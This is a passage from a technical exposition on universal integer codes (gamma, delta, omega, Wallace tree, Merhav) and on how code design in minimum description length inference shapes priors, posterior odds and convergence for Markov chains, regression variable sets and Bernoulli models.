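Filmus proved a stronger result, with whole-number lengths that never decrease. For any infinite sequence of codes, there is a code whose saving over each one grows without limit. The proof merges the sequence into a single list of lengths by adding j bits to the jth code and taking the shortest option for each number. The merged lengths are never more than j bits longer than those of the jth code, and making them grow more slowly gives a code that beats every code in the sequence. Filmus also showed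 that Elias's step of encoding the length with the previous code doesn't always improve the code, although it does when starting from unary.

This is consistent with the optimum found by Yan and colleagues, because they rank codes by the worst ratio of average length to entropy, while Filmus ranks them by their lengths for very large numbers. A code can be optimal by the first standard and still assign longer codewords than another code to every number beyond some point.

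### Infinite averages

Unary's prior has a mean of 2, but gamma's has an infinite mean. Under gamma, the numbers from 2^m to 2^(m+1) - 1 have a total weight of 2^-(m+1), and each is at least 2^m, so this block contributes at least 1/2 to the mean. There are infinitely many such blocks, so their contributions add up to infinity. Delta, omega and log-star give large numbers even more weight than gamma, so their means are infinite too.

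A cap on k makes the mean finite, but the cap then largely determines its value. Under the gamma code, the mean is about 7 with a cap of 1,023 and 14.5 with a cap of 1,048,575. Under the delta code, the mean rises from about 20 to about 3,550 between the same two caps.

Data don't necessarily fix this. Suppose k is the order of a Markov chain and the data are n binary symbols. If the order is n or more, no context occurs twice in the data, so with a flat prior on the transition probabilities each symbol has probability 1/2. All orders from n upwards therefore give the data the same probability. For those orders the posterior is the prior multiplied by a constant, so the posterior mean of k is infinite whatever the data.

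A report of a typical k should therefore use the median or the most probable value. Averaging *predictions* over k is safe, because each predicted probability lies between 0 and 1 and the posterior weights add up to 1.

A universal code can also imply a prior with a finite mean. A code that spends 3 floor(log k) + 1 bits on k satisfies the Kraft inequality, and the argument used for gamma shows that it is universal with K at most 4. After normalising, its prior has a mean of 1.75. But the code needs 28 bits for 1,000, nine more than gamma.

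Omega has a very heavy tail. Each piece of a codeword has an even chance of being the last, so 1/32 of the prior falls on numbers with more than five pieces. The smallest of these is 2^65536, which has 19,729 decimal digits. *Universal Codes for Integers*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Allison and colleagues, reports that codewords of up to a million bits have only 0.9692 of omega's total weight. This prior is absurd as a belief about the order of a Markov chain, but it does little harm as a code, since giving up 1/32 of the probability lengthens the remaining codewords by only 0.05 bits each and doesn't affect the odds between them.

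The delta and omega codes imply distributions with infinite entropy, but the distribution implied by the gamma code has an entropy of 3 bits. This contradicts Allison and colleagues' remark that the distribution implied by a universal code must have infinite entropy.

### Smoother steps and adjustable tails

Allison and colleagues examine a code that Chris Wallace proposed for use in inference. It is based on binary trees in which every node either forks into two or is a leaf. The sender reads a tree from the top, left branch first, and writes 1 for a fork and 0 for a leaf. A codeword is complete as soon as it has one more 0 than 1s. Wallace listed these codewords by length, then alphabetically, and gave the number k the kth codeword. The first four are 0, 100, 10100 and 11000.

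A random-walk argument shows that the code is complete. In repeated tosses of a fair coin, tails will eventually lead heads by one with probability 1, and the tosses up to the first time this happens form a codeword.

The *Wallace tree code* needs about log k + 1.5 log log k bits, plus a bounded term. Its lengths are always odd and go up two bits at a time, so neighbouring numbers never differ by more than a factor of four in prior probability. Allison and colleagues argue that inference needs small, even steps, so that hypotheses of similar rank have similar probabilities. By this standard the tree code is clearly better than omega, whose steps have no upper limit. The tree code is slightly longer than omega for some small numbers (9 bits against 7 for the number 10), equal at 1,000, and four bits shorter at a million. It is shorter for almost all numbers from about 2^15 to a number of 506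 digits. Omega is eventually shorter, but only for numbers too large to matter in statistics.

The same paper introduces *omega-star*, which gives shorter codewords than omega for sufficiently large numbers, though the authors admit that part of the appeal of such codes is "simply fun". Omega's flags amount to a unary count of the pieces in a codeword. Omega-star moves the flags to the front and encodes the count by the same method again instead of in unary. This shortens only codewords with nine or more pieces. The smallest number with nine pieces is a tower of eight 2s, 2^(2^(2^...)), whereas 2^65536 is a tower of only five.

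Merhav's code lets the user choose how fast the prior falls. It is designed for power laws, with frequencies proportional to 1/k^β for some β above 1. Like gamma, it encodes floor(log k) first and then gives the remaining binary digits of k. But where gamma writes floor(log k) in unary, Merhav uses a *Golomb code*, which divides the possible values of floor(log k) into groups of g, then encodes the group in unary and the position within the group in about log g bits. This part of the code grows by one bit each time k doubles g times, so the implied prior falls roughly like 1/k^(1 + 1/g). With g = 1 the code is gamma, and with g = 10 the exponent is 1.1.

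The table shows how many bits each code uses on average beyond the entropy. Merhav chose the best g for each β.

| β | Gamma | Delta | Omega | Merhav's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.316 | 0.218 | 0.084 |
| 1.5 | 0.283 | 0.258 | 0.397 | 0.115 |
| 1.1 | 9.03 | 1.25 | 2.45 | 0.068 |
| 1.01 | 135 | 4.15 | 4.99 | 0.061 |
| 1.001 | 1,430 | 7.42 | 6.04 | 0.058 |

Gamma wastes 1,430 bits at β = 1.001, where the entropy is about 1,450 bits, so it is well within its guaranteed factor of 3. Typical numbers from that distribution have hundreds of digits, so the top rows are more relevant to the sizes of ordinary models. In those rows, the best and worst codes differ by less than a third of a bit on average.

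Merhav's code works only if the user knows β at least roughly, and Merhav proves that no single code works for every β. He takes N values of β, each so much closer to 1 than the one before that their distributions put most of their probability on separate ranges of numbers. A code has a total weight of 1 to divide among the N ranges, so at least one range gets no more than 1/N. For numbers drawn from that range's distribution, the code wastes at least (1/2) log N - 1 bits on average, and this waste has no upper limit because N can be as large as we like.

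## How are codes built by listing models in order of size?

An integer code is enough for models that somebody has already ranked from most to least probable. Nobody can rank a million sets of variables one by one, but sorting them by size is easy. An *enumeration code* first states a model's size s and then its position in an agreed list of all models of that size. If there are N(s) of them, the length is

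L(M) = L(s) + log N(s)

and the corresponding prior is

P(M) = P(s) / N(s)

The designer chooses a prior P(s) on model size s, and the N(s) models of that size share its weight equally. The prior in *A Minimum Message Length Criterion for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) has this form. The weights of all the models add up to 1 whenever the prior on size does. A model can have a low weight either because its size is improbable or because many other models have the same size.

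The method comes from *enumerative source coding*, a way of compressing data that engineers worked out in the 1960s and early 1970s. To send a binary string of known length, the sender states the number of 1s and then the string's position, in alphabetical order, among all strings with that many 1s. The sender can find the position by counting, without writing out the list. For example, 01010 is one of ten five-digit strings with two 1s. Three of the ten start with 00 and one starts with 0100. These four come before 01010, so it is fifth.

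### Sets of variables

A regression equation predicts one quantity from several others, and the modeller has to decide which of p candidate variables to include. We can write a set of variables as a binary string with a 1 for each variable in the set, so the same method applies. There are p + 1 possible sizes, and C(p,k) = p!/(k!(p-k)!) sets of size k. If all sizes have equal weight, a set of k variables takes

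log(p + 1) + log C(p,k)

bits. The table gives the lengths for 20 candidate variables.

| Variables in the set | Sets of that size | Bits for size | Bits for position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.39 | 4.32 | 8.71 |
| 2 | 190 | 4.39 | 7.57 | 11.96 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 4.39 | 13.92 | 18.31 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 4.39 | 17.50 | 21.89 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 |

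The obvious alternative is a flat code, which uses 20 bits for each of the 2^20 sets. The enumeration code is shorter for sets of up to 6 variables or at least 14, and longer for sets of 7 to 13. The enumeration code makes a particular set of two variables 972 times as probable as a particular set of ten, while the flat code makes them equally probable.

The flat code's prior strongly favors some sizes over others, even though the code may look neutral. It gives an 88% probability that the set has between 7 and 13 variables, and a probability of about one in 5,000 that it has two or fewer. Under the enumeration code, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/7.

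Both priors give each variable a one-half chance of being in the set. The flat prior amounts to tossing a fair coin for each variable. The enumeration prior amounts to tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, derive this equivalence for binary strings by averaging over all biases, which gives each string with k 1s among n symbols the probability

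1 / [(n + 1) × C(n,k)]

If a coin's bias is unknown, its past tosses give information about the next one. If none of the first ten variables is in the set, the chance that the eleventh is in it falls from 1/2 to 1/12. Under the flat prior, it stays at 1/2.

The code also corrects for the number of candidates tried. Going from no variables to one adds 4.3 bits when there are 20 candidates and 10 bits when there are 1,000. This is the same kind of cost as the 3.6 bits for naming one of Wallace's twelve cosmic-ray windows. For larger sets, *A General Framework for Bayes Structured Linear Models* (2015) uses the bound

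log C(p,k) ≤ k log(ep/k)

where e is 2.718. Naming the variables therefore takes at most log(p/k) + 1.44 bits for each one.

In the last row of the table, the set of all 20 variables has as short a codeword as the empty set. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) requires a code for models to assign longer codewords to more complex models, and this part of the code doesn't do that. The preference for small sets has to come from another part of the code, usually the bits needed to state a coefficient for each variable.

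According to *MDL Denoising Revisited*, people customarily leave the choice of model class out of the message, which is usually harmless because there are few classes. But a program that cleans up a noisy image represents it by n coefficients and decides which to keep, so there are 2^n choices. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, n is 262,144. Stating how many coefficients to keep takes only 18 bits, but if the program keeps 5% of them, stating which ones takes about 75,000 bits, or 5.7 bits for each coefficient kept.

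### Markov chains and the precision of parameters

When the models are sets of variables, there are finitely many of each size. For Markov chains, the designer must first make the list for each size finite by restricting the transition probabilities to a grid of values, just as they would for a coin's chance of heads.

Grünwald gives what he calls a very crude code for binary Markov chains. It states the order k in 2 log k + 1 bits. A chain of order k has 2^k parameters, one for each possible context (the previous k symbols), and each parameter is the chance that a 1 comes next. If the receiver knows that there are n symbols of data, the number of 1s following a given context is one of the n + 1 whole numbers from 0 to n. These counts determine the best-fitting parameters, so the code uses log(n + 1) bits per parameter and its total length is

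2 log k + 1 + 2^k log(n + 1)

Grünwald's printed formula has k where 2^k should be, although his text gives the right number of parameters. For an order-3 chain and 100 symbols, the misprint would reduce the parameter part from 53 bits to 20.

Grünwald reserves codewords only for parameter values that could fit the data best. Any other value would lengthen the description of the data without shortening that of the model. He then observes that the code still has too many codewords. Neighbouring values are about 1/n apart, but a spacing of about 1/√n gives a shorter total message, with roughly (1/2) log n bits per parameter. The table compares the two spacings for n = 100, leaving out the bits for the order.

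| Order | Parameters | Bits at log(n + 1) each | Bits at (1/2) log n each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 53.3 | 26.6 |

Stating the order takes 1 bit for order 1 and 4.2 bits for order 3. With the fine grid, an order-3 chain must therefore save 43 bits on the data to beat an order-1 chain. With the coarse grid, it must save only about 23 bits, apart from a constant that depends on the order but not on n. So the choice of grid can easily determine which order gives the shorter total code.

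The coarse grid is enough because a small error in the parameter barely lengthens the description of the data. Suppose that 100 tosses of a coin produce 50 heads, so the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.5. Using 0.51 instead adds only 0.03 bits to the description of the data, while 0.55 adds 0.7 bits and 0.6 adds 2.9 bits. This loss grows with the square of the error, whereas doubling the spacing of the grid always saves one bit in stating the parameter.

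The best spacing balances the two effects. For 100 tosses and a chance of heads near one half, it is about 0.17, and rounding then adds 0.7 bits on average. The factor of 1/2 arises because this loss depends on n times the square of the spacing. With 100 times as much data, the best grid is only ten times finer, so stating a value takes log 10 = 3.3 more bits, which is half of log 100 (6.6 bits).

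The grid can't be evenly spaced, because its values must be closer together near 0 and 1. If 100 tosses produce a single head and the nearest usable value is 0.1, rounding to it lengthens the encoded data by 10 bits. This is why Grünwald and Roos give a length of (1/2) log n bits per parameter, plus a constant, only for "clever" choices of the grid and its weights.

That constant can matter in small samples. An order-3 chain has eight contexts, so each context occurs only about 12 times in 100 symbols. A grid suited to 12 observations needs about 1.8 bits per parameter, not 3.3.

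Changing the second part of the message, which encodes the data, can also remove the fine grid's waste. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, the first part states that count exactly, in 6.7 bits. The ordinary code for the data then takes 100 bits, as if any string of 100 tosses were still possible. But only C(100,50) strings have 50 heads, and identifying one of them takes 96.3 bits. Boullé and colleagues explain that the ordinary code wastes probability on strings with the wrong count. Listing only the strings with the stated count shortens the total from 106.7 bits to 103.0 without changing the grid.

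### Choices behind a "natural" code

Grünwald says that practitioners have often used "reasonable" codes, which start by dividing the models by dimension in some "natural" way. Designing such a code involves several decisions, each of which can change the prior by many bits.

One choice is what to count as size. Suppose the candidates are polynomials of degree up to 10, there are 100 data points, and each coefficient takes (1/2) log 100 = 3.3 bits. If size means degree, the description of x^10 states the degree and then 11 coefficients, ten of them zero, which takes 40 bits in total. If size means the number of terms, the description states that there is one term, then gives its power and its coefficient, which takes 10.4 bits.

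*Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (Friedman and Goldszmidt, 2013) uses *Bayesian networks*, graphs whose arrows show which variables (the "parents") each variable depends on. In its example, whether an alarm sounds depends on whether it is armed, whether there is a burglary, and whether there is an earthquake. A full table needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the three parents. An unarmed alarm never sounds, so four of the eight are the same, and a table with one default row for those four cases needs only five probabilities. A decision tree needs only four, because an armed alarm is also equally likely to sound during a burglary with or without an earthquake.

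With 1,000 observations and Friedman and Goldszmidt's codes, the full table takes 39.9 bits, the default table 34.0 and the tree 29.5, though all three describe the same probabilities. The figures for the default table and the tree include the bits that describe their layout. Friedman and Goldszmidt warn that a program using full tables may leave out the earthquake when data are scarce, because adding it as a third parent doubles the number of probabilities from four to eight.

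The designer of a code must also decide whether to count relabelled copies as separate models. Of the 20 ways to draw three links among four named points, 12 form a path, four form a star and four form a triangle with one point left over. A path therefore has probability 0.6 if every drawing has equal weight, but 1/3 if every shape does. Counting drawings makes sense when the points are real variables with their own names, but less sense when the labels are arbitrary, as with the classes that Wallace and Boulton's program found among the seals. Seven classes can be numbered in 7! = 5,040 ways, so a code that treats each numbering as a separate model makes the description 12.3 bits too long.

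*Description Length*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, recommends a code in which each codeword describes one decision tree and each tree has one codeword. People often break this rule with sets, because the easiest way to describe a set is to list its members. For regression, *Extending the Use of MDL for High-Dimensional Problems* (Wei, Wong and Lee, 2022) uses log p bits to name each selected variable, so k variables take k log p bits. As with the terms of an equation, each set then has k! codewords, one for each order, and the code also includes codewords for lists that name the same variable twice. With 1,000 candidates, going from three variables to ten adds 70 bits under this code but 50 under the enumeration code.

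Wei and colleagues' formula also has no term for the number of variables, so the receiver couldn't tell where the list ends. The weights of all the sets add up to (1 + 1/p)^p, which is close to 2.7 when p is large and so violates the Kraft inequality. Normalising the weights fixes this and adds about 1.4 bits to each set's code length. The resulting prior includes each variable independently with probability 1/(p + 1), so the expected number of variables in the set is slightly less than one, however many candidates there are.

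The same two codes can describe a variable's parents in a Bayesian network. Both start with the number of parents. Friedman and Goldszmidt then list the parents one by one, while *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011) describes a code that gives the parent set's position among all sets of that size. For three parents in a network of 37 variables, the list code takes 20.8 bits and the position code takes 18.1 bits.

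Codes can also waste codewords on models that can't occur. Grünwald's code for an order-3 chain allows each of the eight counts to be anything from 0 to 100. But only 97 of the 100 symbols have three symbols before them, so the eight counts can't add up to more than 97. Identifying one combination from a list of those within this limit takes 38 bits, compared with 53 for the original code. For an order-1 chain, the same correction saves only one bit, so the original code has a hidden bias against higher orders.

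A similar bias can arise when a code repeats a small waste many times. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes lists of subgroups, each defined by conditions on a few variables. Its code uses Rissanen's log-star code for the number of subgroups. For each subgroup, it uses log-star again for the number of variables, then gives the position of the chosen set of variables among all sets of that size, and finally the conditions. In an example with 17 variables, the code uses 11.1 bits to specify that there is one subgroup and which two variables it uses. Log-star has no upper limit, so about 26% of its probability falls on impossible subgroups with more than 17 variables. This adds 0.43 bits per subgroup, so a list of ten subgroups is 4.3 bits longer than necessary.

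Some duplicates barely lengthen the code. A first-order Markov chain with two equal parameters is equivalent to a coin, which the code has already listed under order 0. On Grünwald's grid for 100 symbols, only 101 of the 10,201 parameter pairs have equal values, so removing them would save about 0.01 bits.

In regression, duplicates can be more common. If one candidate variable is a length in feet and another is the same length in metres, a set containing both is redundant. *A General Framework for Bayes Structured Linear Models* leaves such sets out of the list. With 20 candidates, this removes one of the 190 pairs and 24% of the sets of ten, which shortens the codewords of the remaining sets of ten by 0.4 bits. The list still has two entries for the same model when two sets differ only in whether they include the length in feet or in metres.

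Finally, the designer has to decide whether size has an upper limit. *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation* (2021) uses log M bits for a model's place in a list of at most M, and log-star if there is no limit. As a rule of thumb, *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists* instead uses an integer code for quantities where larger means more complex, and equal lengths for choosing an element of a set when there is no prior knowledge. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) notes that an integer code needn't cover arbitrarily large numbers in practice.

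These rules can conflict. The number of variables in a regression has a known limit, which suggests equal weights for all sizes, but a larger number also means a more complex model, which suggests an integer code. With 20 candidate variables, changing from equal weights to log-star (applied to k + 1) raises the odds of a particular set of two against a particular set of ten from 972 to 1 to about 14,000 to 1. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) also uses a prior that picks a size first and then a random set of that size, but it recommends weights that fall more steeply than log-star's, slightly faster than exponentially with size.

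The limit is often a choice too. If somebody adds 20 candidate variables to the original 20, the odds of the two-variable set against the ten-variable set rise from 972:1 to about 1.1 million:1, even with equal weights for all sizes. This happens even though neither set has changed and the new variables may have nothing to do with the problem.

Grünwald does state one firm rule, which is that the code for models must not change with the amount of data. Otherwise, for every n, someone could give equally long codewords to all chains of order n - 1 whose parameters are 0 or 1. One of those chains reproduces the data perfectly, so the shortest message would always name it, however much data arrived. (Read strictly, the rule also excludes his own code for Markov chains, whose grid gets finer as n grows.)

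The rule doesn't determine any of the decisions above. Grünwald calls the two-part method "crude MDL", and after improving his Markov code he admits that the method lacks "a sound theoretical principle for designing and improving codes".

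## How much do a few bits of code length change the inference?

Two reasonable codes for the same models can easily differ by 10 or 20 bits, as the codes for Markov chains and sets of variables did. There is no agreed principle for choosing between them. Whether the difference matters depends on the amount of data, how the difference grows with the size of the model, and whether the user picks one model or averages over all of them.

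### Odds, messages and mixtures

If changing the code lengthens model A's codeword by d bits relative to model B's, the posterior odds of A against B fall by a factor of 2^d, whatever the data. Three extra bits divide the odds by 8, and ten divide them by 1,024.

The effect of a few extra bits depends on the odds before they are added. Suppose A and B are the only candidates and the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of A, so A has a posterior probability of 0.99. Adding three bits to A's code length lowers that probability to 0.93, and adding ten bits lowers it to 0.09. If the odds are instead a billion to one, adding ten bits still leaves A ahead by about a million to one.

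Suppose that two codes differ by at most c bits on every model. At worst, switching codes lengthens A's codeword by c bits and shortens B's by c bits. This changes the gap between them by 2c bits, so the odds change by at most a factor of 2^(2c). For example, the gamma and delta codes differ by at most 3 bits on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023, so switching between them changes the odds between any two of those numbers by at most a factor of 64. The largest change is actually a factor of 16, because delta is at most 3 bits shorter and at most 1 bit longer than gamma in that range.

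The length of the shortest message changes by at most c bits. The model that gives the shortest message under the first code is still available under the second, with a message at most c bits longer, and the same holds in the other direction. So two such codes compress the data almost equally well, even if their shortest messages use different models.

A similar argument works for the *Bayes mixture*, which predicts by averaging all the models with their posterior weights. Under a complete code, the mixture gives the whole data set D the probability

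ξ(D) = sum over all M of 2^-L(M) × P(D|M)

The mixture's probability for the data, ξ(D), is a sum over models of each model's prior weight times the probability it gives the data. The mixture's *log loss*, added up over all observations, is -log ξ(D). Suppose two codes never differ by more than c bits in the length they give a model. Each term in one mixture's sum is then at least 2^-c times the matching term in the other's. The same is true of the sums, so the mixtures' total losses differ by at most c bits. (If the codes are incomplete, normalising can add up to another c bits.) This holds for any data, even if none of the models is true. Over a million predictions, a difference of ten bits averages 0.00001 bits per prediction.

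### How much data a bit is worth

The data can cancel a handicap, and the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how fast. For a true distribution P and a rival Q, it is

D(P||Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The relative entropy D(P||Q) is the average number of bits per observation that the code for P saves over the code for Q when the data come from P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. After n independent observations, the average saving is n × D(P||Q), so if P takes d more bits to describe than Q, it takes about d / D(P||Q) observations to make up the difference.

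For a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads and a rival model in which the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or 0.029 bits per toss. If the correct model's code is ten bits longer than the rival's, it therefore takes about 344 tosses to offset the difference. The table gives the same calculation for other coins.

| True chance of heads | Bits saved per toss over a fair coin | Tosses to cancel 1 bit | Tosses to cancel 10 bits |
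|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 2 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 5 | 53 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 34 | 344 |
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 3,466 | 34,655 |

Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, prove that if both chances of heads lie between 1/4 and 3/4, the divergence is about 2.9 to 3.8 times the square of their difference. Halving the difference therefore makes the handicap last roughly four times as long.

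These numbers are averages. Compared with the fair coin, the 0.6 coin shortens the encoded data by 0.26 bits for each head and lengthens it by 0.32 bits for each tail. After 344 tosses, the total saving averages ten bits with a standard deviation of 5.3 bits, so there is only about an even chance that it has made up for the 0.6 coin's codeword being ten bits longer. The 0.6 coin needs about 800 tosses for a 95% chance of giving the shorter total description, compared with about 260 if the codewords were equally long.

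The longest delays occur when two models are nearly indistinguishable, and then the wrong one predicts almost as well. Predicting 344 tosses with the fair coin adds 344 × 0.029 ≈ 10 bits of log loss. The 34,655 tosses in the last row of the table also add 10 bits. So a d-bit handicap between two models adds roughly d bits of log loss in total, however similar the models are. The handicap matters little for predicting the next toss, but it can greatly delay finding out whether the coin is fair.

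### Constant differences and growing ones

A model Q with a codeword of L(Q) bits has two costs when it describes n observations from P. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, add them up per observation:

L(Q)/n + D(P||Q)

The *index of resolvability* is the smallest value, over all the models Q in the code, of Q's codeword length divided by n plus the relative entropy, in bits, from the true distribution to Q. Suppose a fair coin has a 1-bit codeword, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 has an 11-bit codeword, and the 0.6 coin is the true one. For 100 tosses, the sum is 0.039 for the fair coin and 0.11 for the 0.6 coin, so the false model is the better choice. For 1,000 tosses, the sums are 0.030 and 0.011, so the true model is better. The codeword term shrinks as 1/n, whereas the relative entropy for a wrong model stays the same.

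A difference of at most c bits between two codes therefore stops mattering once there is enough data, and a difference that is the same for every model never matters. A difference *per component* is more serious because it grows with the number of components. Suppose a model can have up to 50 components, each of which shortens the data by 5 bits. If the code uses 4 bits per component, including all 50 makes the message 50 bits shorter. If it uses 6 bits per component, including them makes the message 50 bits longer. The change of two bits per component shifts the odds between the full model and the empty one by a factor of 2^100.

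The gap in code length between the two parameter grids for Markov chains grows with the order of the chain. For 100 symbols, the fine grid uses 3.3 more bits per parameter than the coarse one, which adds up to 7 bits for a chain of order 1 and 214 bits for a chain of order 6. No constant c bounds the difference for every order, so the limit of 2^(2c) on the change in the odds doesn't apply.

Listing k variables one by one, instead of giving the set's position in an enumeration, adds log k! bits, which grows slightly faster than k. The difference in length between the gamma and delta codes also has no upper limit, but it grows only about as fast as log k, so it stays small for models of ordinary size.

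Enough data will still overcome the penalty on any particular chain, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of extra bits. In some problems, the number of components worth including rises with the amount of data, as when a program approximates a smooth curve with more and more straight pieces. If the program adds one piece for every 50 observations, an extra bit per piece adds 0.02 bits per observation, and more data won't reduce that.

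### Why a fixed code finds the true model in the end

Under a fixed code, the number of extra bits needed to describe the true model rather than a given alternative stays the same, while the number of bits the true model saves in encoding the data keeps growing. Grünwald uses the law of large numbers to make this precise for independent observations. The average saving per observation converges to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is positive, so the total saving eventually exceeds any fixed difference in model code length and stays above it. If the list of models is finite, the true model gives the shortest total code length from some point on.

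An infinite list of models needs a further argument, because at any time one of infinitely many false models might happen to fit the data extremely well. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) give an argument that again relies on a prefix-free set of strings.

If the codeword of a false model Q is d bits longer than that of the true model P, the probability that Q *ever* gives a message as short as P's is at most 2^-d, however long the data continue. For Q's message to be as short, the data must be at least 2^d times as probable under Q as under P. Among the strings of data at which this first happens, none is a prefix of another, so their probabilities under Q add up to at most 1. Each string's probability under P is at most 2^-d times its probability under Q, so their probabilities under P add up to at most 2^-d.

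Adding up these chances shows that the probability of any rival in a group ever drawing level is at most the group's total weight divided by the true model's weight. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all the models have a finite sum, so we can make the total weight of the remaining models as small as we like by removing enough of the heaviest ones. For example, if the true model has a 10-bit codeword, a group with a total weight of 2^-20 has less than one chance in a thousand of ever producing the winner. So almost certainly only finitely many models will ever be in contention, and the argument for finite lists covers those.

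That last step requires the data to keep distinguishing the models. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the data don't. The true model always produces 0, and a rival gives the symbol 1 a probability of 2^-t at step t. If their prior weights are 1/8 and 7/8, the true model starts 2.8 bits behind. It gains 1 bit at the first step, 0.42 at the second and 0.19 at the third, but its gains over an infinite sequence total only 1.8 bits, so it never catches up. In another of their examples, the model that gives the shortest message keeps switching between two models forever with probability at least 3/4.

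The predictions eventually become accurate even in these cases. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proves that if a countable list of models contains the true one, the model with the shortest message eventually gives every future event nearly the same probability as the true model does. The theorem doesn't assume that observations are independent or that the models are distinguishable. A later section covers what can happen when the true model isn't on the list.

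The choice of code still matters. Grünwald points out that the amount of data needed depends on both the true model and the code, and that long-run consistency "certainly does not justify the use of arbitrary codes".

The argument also fails if the code can change with the amount of data, because then the handicap can grow too. Under Grünwald's code with codewords only for chains of order n-1 whose parameters are 0 or 1, a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads has no codeword, so it could never be chosen, however much data it generated.

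This code is very wasteful. A chain of order n-1 has 2^(n-1) contexts, each with a parameter of 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^(n-1)) ways to set the parameters. (Grünwald's text gives 2^(n-1), which is the number of contexts.) With five symbols of data, the message needs 16 bits for the parameters and 4 for the first four symbols, from which the chain starts, so it uses 20 bits to convey 5. It is selected only because ordinary chains have no codewords. Reserving half of the prior for a fixed code for ordinary chains would make each of their codewords one bit longer than in that fixed code and would solve the problem.

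The outcome therefore depends on how fast the handicap grows. The 0.6 coin saves 0.029 bits per toss over the fair coin, so it would stay behind forever if its codeword grew by 0.03 bits per toss. Growth like log n is much less of a problem, because after a million tosses log n is only 20 bits, while the 0.6 coin has saved about 29,000 bits. This is why Grünwald's own code for Markov chains, whose grid gets finer as n grows, doesn't have the same problem.

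### Averaging the models or picking one

A predictor that eventually finds the true model can still make many bad predictions first. Poland and Hutter studied how large the total error can be when the data arrive one symbol at a time and the predictor gives probabilities for the next symbol. The loss at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the possible symbols. The *expected cumulative loss* is the total loss over an infinite sequence, averaged over the sequences that the true model could produce.

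If the true model has an L-bit codeword, its prior weight is w = 2^-L. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected cumulative squared loss of the Bayes mixture is at most ln(1/w), or about 0.69 × L, where ln is the natural logarithm. The mixture's probability for the data is a sum of positive terms, and the true model's term is w × P(D), where P(D) is the probability it gives the data. The sum is at least as large as this term, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true model's by at most L bits. At each step, the squared loss is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence in natural units, and these divergences add up to the expected excess log loss.

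Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways to predict with MDL, which uses only the shortest message. *Static* MDL, the usual method, finds the model with the shortest total message and uses its predictions. *Dynamic* MDL finds a new shortest message for each possible next symbol and gives the symbols probabilities proportional to 2^-length. Their 2004 paper, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, gives bounds of order 1/w for both methods. The 2005 version gives 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic MDL and 21/w for static MDL.

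| Codeword of the true model | Bayes mixture | Dynamic MDL | Static MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 1,031 | 21,504 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | 1,048,590 | 22,020,096 |

Ten extra bits add 6.9 to the upper limit for the mixture but multiply the upper limits for MDL by about 1,000. MDL might do much better than its limits in practice, but Poland and Hutter give examples in which it does lose an amount proportional to 1/w.

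Suppose N models have equal weights and each predicts a single sequence with certainty. The true sequence is all 1s, and each false model switches from predicting 1s to predicting 0s at a different step. At each of the first N-1 steps, exactly one surviving model predicts 0 and the rest predict 1. Dynamic MDL compares the best message ending in 0 with the best message ending in 1. These are equally long, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1/2 at each of these steps. With 1,024 models, which need 10-bit codewords, its total loss is 511.5. (Static MDL's loss depends on how it breaks ties, and could be as high as 2,046.) The mixture counts how many surviving models predict each symbol, so at first it gives 0 a probability of only 1/1,024, and its total loss is about 1.3.

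The other example, from Poland and Hutter's *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (2004), uses only coins. The true model is a fair coin, and its rivals have chances of heads of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the last. There are 2^N coins in all, and every codeword has N bits. If the loss counts only the squared error in the chance of heads, static MDL's expected cumulative loss is at least (2^N - 5)/84. This is about 12 for N = 10 and about 12,500 for N = 20, compared with upper bounds of 3.5 and 6.9 for the mixture.

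The loss is so large because each of the 2^N - 1 rival coins is used for a while and adds to it. A coin at distance δ from the truth remains plausible for a number of tosses proportional to 1/δ², and adds about δ² to the loss on each toss for which it is used. Each rival therefore adds about the same total, however close it is to the truth. According to Poland and Hutter, the result seems to depend more on the arrangement and weights of the false models than on the weight of the true one. It still holds if the true coin has twice the weight of the others, so making its codeword one bit shorter doesn't help.

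Most of this loss comes extremely late. With N = 10, the closest rival differs from the fair coin by 2^-1024, and ruling it out takes about 4^1024 tosses. After a million tosses, only about ten of the 1,023 rivals have been ruled out. The error at any particular time is small, and its expected square falls roughly as 1/n. After 1,000 tosses, Poland and Hutter's upper bound on this expected square is 0.055 if the true coin has a 10-bit codeword and 0.062 if it has a 20-bit codeword. By this measure ten extra bits hardly matter, and Poland and Hutter call this behaviour "tolerable in practice". They find the example with deterministic sequences more worrying, because its error stays large at each of the first N-1 steps.

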